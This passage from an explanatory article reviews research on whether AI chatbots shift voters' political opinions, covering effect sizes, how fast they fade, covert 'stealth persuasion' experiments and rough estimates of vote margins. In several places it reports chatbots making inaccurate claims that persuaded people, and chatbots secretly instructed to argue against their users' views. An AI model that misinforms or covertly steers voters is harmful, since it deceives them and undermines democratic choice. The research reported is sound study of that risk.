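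Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants could hardly tell when the chatbot was making things up. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that, in the *Nature* experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A long, specific answer could therefore persuade a voter while misinforming them.

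Most of the persuasion had worn off five to ten months after the conversations, when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign using such conversations to win votes would do best to hold them shortly before people vote.

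Voting is an action, and an opinion rated from 0 to 100 may not predict it. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised average donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

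*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior. These experiments didn't measure voting, though, and signing a petition or giving away a bonus at the end of a chat is much easier than voting against one's party weeks later.

### Slant without a campaigner

Most voters who ask a chatbot about their ballot use one that nobody has told to campaign, but it may still influence them through a slant they can't see. Jillian Fisher led a University of Washington study of AI's potential influence on political decisions and discussed the study on Seattle public radio station KUOW, in *Making political decisions with the help of voter guides, pamphlets and... ChatGPT?* Other experiments have measured the influence of ordinary chatbots.

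*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments that models told to argue for a side moved people towards it. When the same models gave information in their usual way, they didn't detectably move people towards the models' own political positions. The result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A chatbot that leans left on a political questionnaire evidently doesn't always move its users left.

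Ordinary chatbots can still change opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans either discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, or chat about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes, and 44% of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views on US political issues. Across everyone who discussed policy, answers on those issues moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

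These two sets of results are compatible if people's views moved in different directions. Learning how a carbon tax works may make one person more supportive of it and another less. Many people then change their minds, but the total for each side changes much less.

Hewitt and colleagues also compared the changes in opinion with those from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Opinions tended to move the same way in both, which suggests that the chatbots were informing people more than manipulating them. But only the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, perhaps because participants talked with other citizens.

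The six models had similar effects on opinions, although Chen and colleagues found clear differences between models told to persuade. The instructions a company gives its chatbot may therefore matter more than which chatbot a voter uses. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that models also shifted opinions in spoken conversations, even without instructions to persuade.

A company or a hacker could also tell a chatbot to argue for one side without users knowing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

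Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' broader measure of attitudes, the open conversation's effect was still more than ten times as large (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations). The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

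This is good evidence that a slanted chatbot has little effect on people who mostly use it for recipes and work email. It is weaker evidence about voters who ask for help with their ballots, because they raise the subject themselves and want an answer. For them, the effect of a hidden slant could lie anywhere between the two results. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 3 points would remain after several months.

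Chatbots may influence people's political views less by flattering them than by arguing with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that used chatbots to try to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. Attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, by contrast, evidence that agreed with people's beliefs made them more confident. People usually already hold their political opinions with some confidence, so a flattering chatbot may have less to add.

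### What an ordinary voter does differently

None of these experiments measured how asking an ordinary chatbot about the ballot changed an ordinary voter's vote. The participants were volunteers, and the largest effects came from chatbots that researchers had told to argue for a side. The voter guides in the Stanford and Toronto experiments used checked sources. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to everyday use, but they assigned the topics and asked about policies, not candidates.

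An ordinary voter hasn't agreed to a 14-minute argument and can choose the question and stop after one answer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that nearly 90% of what users write in political conversations with AI involves seeking information, writing or processing documents. People may still absorb a slant while doing these things.

Campaigns also face the problem of getting voters to engage with a chatbot at all. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Persuasion experiments mostly measure acceptance, since they pay people to receive the message. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage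 with these chatbots." During the midterms, campaigns experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

Voters who choose to consult a chatbot don't have to be persuaded to read its answers. A slant in ChatGPT could therefore reach people whom a campaign's own chatbot never would, though it would probably influence them less.

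### How many votes chatbots could have moved

A rough calculation can still limit how much chatbots might have mattered in a contest between two well-known candidates. Three numbers determine the share of voters who switch:

share who switch = share who use chatbots × share of those who oppose the candidate × share of opponents who switch

Suppose that 8% of voters used chatbots for election information, as Pew found among all adults, and that half of them opposed a given candidate. If one in 21 of those opponents switched, as in the Harris experiment, about 0.19% of all voters would switch (0.08 × 0.5 × 1/21). Each voter who moves directly from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by at most 0.38 percentage points. In a House race with 300,000 votes, about 570 people would switch, and the margin would change by at most about 1,140 votes.

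That would happen only if every chatbot promoted the same candidate about as strongly as a chatbot that researchers had told to campaign, and if the full effect lasted until people voted.

| Assumption | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot campaigns for the same candidate | 0.19% | 0.38 points |
| The same, but only a third of the effect lasts until the vote | 0.06% | 0.13 points |
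| Half the chatbots campaign for each candidate, at the Harris and Trump rates | 0.15% | 0.08 points |
| Every chatbot campaigns for the same candidate, and one in ten opponents switches, as in Canada and Poland | 0.40% | 0.80 points |
| Every chatbot campaigns for the same candidate, and 20% of voters use chatbots | 0.48% | 0.95 points |

Almost as many people switch in the third row as in the first, but the switches mostly cancel out, which is why the direction of the push matters so much. The assumption that chatbots all lean the same way has some support, since several tests found that most models lean left. The assumption that they push as hard as a campaign chatbot is much less realistic, because models left to answer in their usual way did not detectably move people towards their own side. The true effect in a Senate or governor's race was probably far below 0.38 points.

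The calculation isn't a strict ceiling. It leaves out readers of Google's AI Overviews and people who talked to a chatbot many times.

It also leaves out turnout. In a survey just after Britain's 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues found that 40% of people who had used chatbots for political information felt that the chatbots had some influence on their voting intentions. Of those, 79% said the chatbots had encouraged them to vote. People are poor judges of what influenced them, but the Stanford guide also raised intentions to vote. If chatbots bring more people to the polls, they help whichever candidates those people already favored.

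### Why down-ballot races could differ

Voters in a down-ballot race often have no existing opinion for a chatbot to overcome. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy proposal supported it after talking to the AI. In the *Nature* experiment, about 5% switched to Harris. Some of the 48% might have moved towards support anyway, and persuading people about a policy is different from persuading them about a candidate. But few people have spent years forming a view of a policy proposal, as most Americans have of Trump. The AI also outperformed human persuaders by a wider margin among people who knew less about the issue.

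Vargiu and Nai's commentary supports the same conclusion. In the American part of the *Nature* study, chatbots had a larger effect on a state ballot measure than on the presidential race. Party labels don't help voters decide on a ballot measure, just as they don't help in a primary or a nonpartisan contest.

A voter who asks Claude about a list of judges while filling in a mail ballot may vote on the answer within minutes, before any of its effect fades or an opponent can reply.

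The formula for switchers doesn't suit such a race, because many voters have no preferred candidate to switch from. Suppose that 20,000 people vote for a county judge and 8% of them, or 1,600, ask a chatbot. Suppose also that a third of those 1,600, or about 530, have no preference and follow its suggestion. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly, a chatbot that always suggested the same candidate would change the margin by about 530 votes, or 2.7 percentage points. If it suggested that candidate 60% of the time and the opponent 40%, the margin would change by about 107 votes, or half a point.

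The third is an invented figure that no experiment has measured. Chatbots also often refuse to name a candidate. But the European and Japanese tests, in which chatbots recommended the same party to similar voters, make the 2.7-point case more plausible. A few such contests would be enough for chatbots to decide a local election somewhere, probably without anyone noticing.

### Looking for effects in November 2026

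Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. Campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can now use models that out-argue champion debaters, so he thinks any success at persuasion should be visible by now. In September, Simon (2026) had made the milder argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks.

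Tadepalli's argument is strongest against predictions of a large effect. If chatbots had moved Senate races by five points, pollsters and campaigns would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence about small effects, because nobody could detect a 0.1-point change from election results, and county judge races usually have no polls to compare with the result.

Comparing chatbot users with other voters wouldn't settle the matter either, because chatbot users are younger on average and differ in other ways that affect how they vote. In a better test, researchers would choose people at random before an election, encourage half of them to research their ballots with a chatbot, and later compare how the two halves voted. Researchers could use official records to see who turned out, but they would have to rely on people to report whom they voted for.

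The Stanford team's planned work with VoteMate comes close to this for one tool. The researchers intend to test whether VoteMate's assistant gives people the knowledge they need to decide on their own ballots, and how it compares with the other sources voters use.
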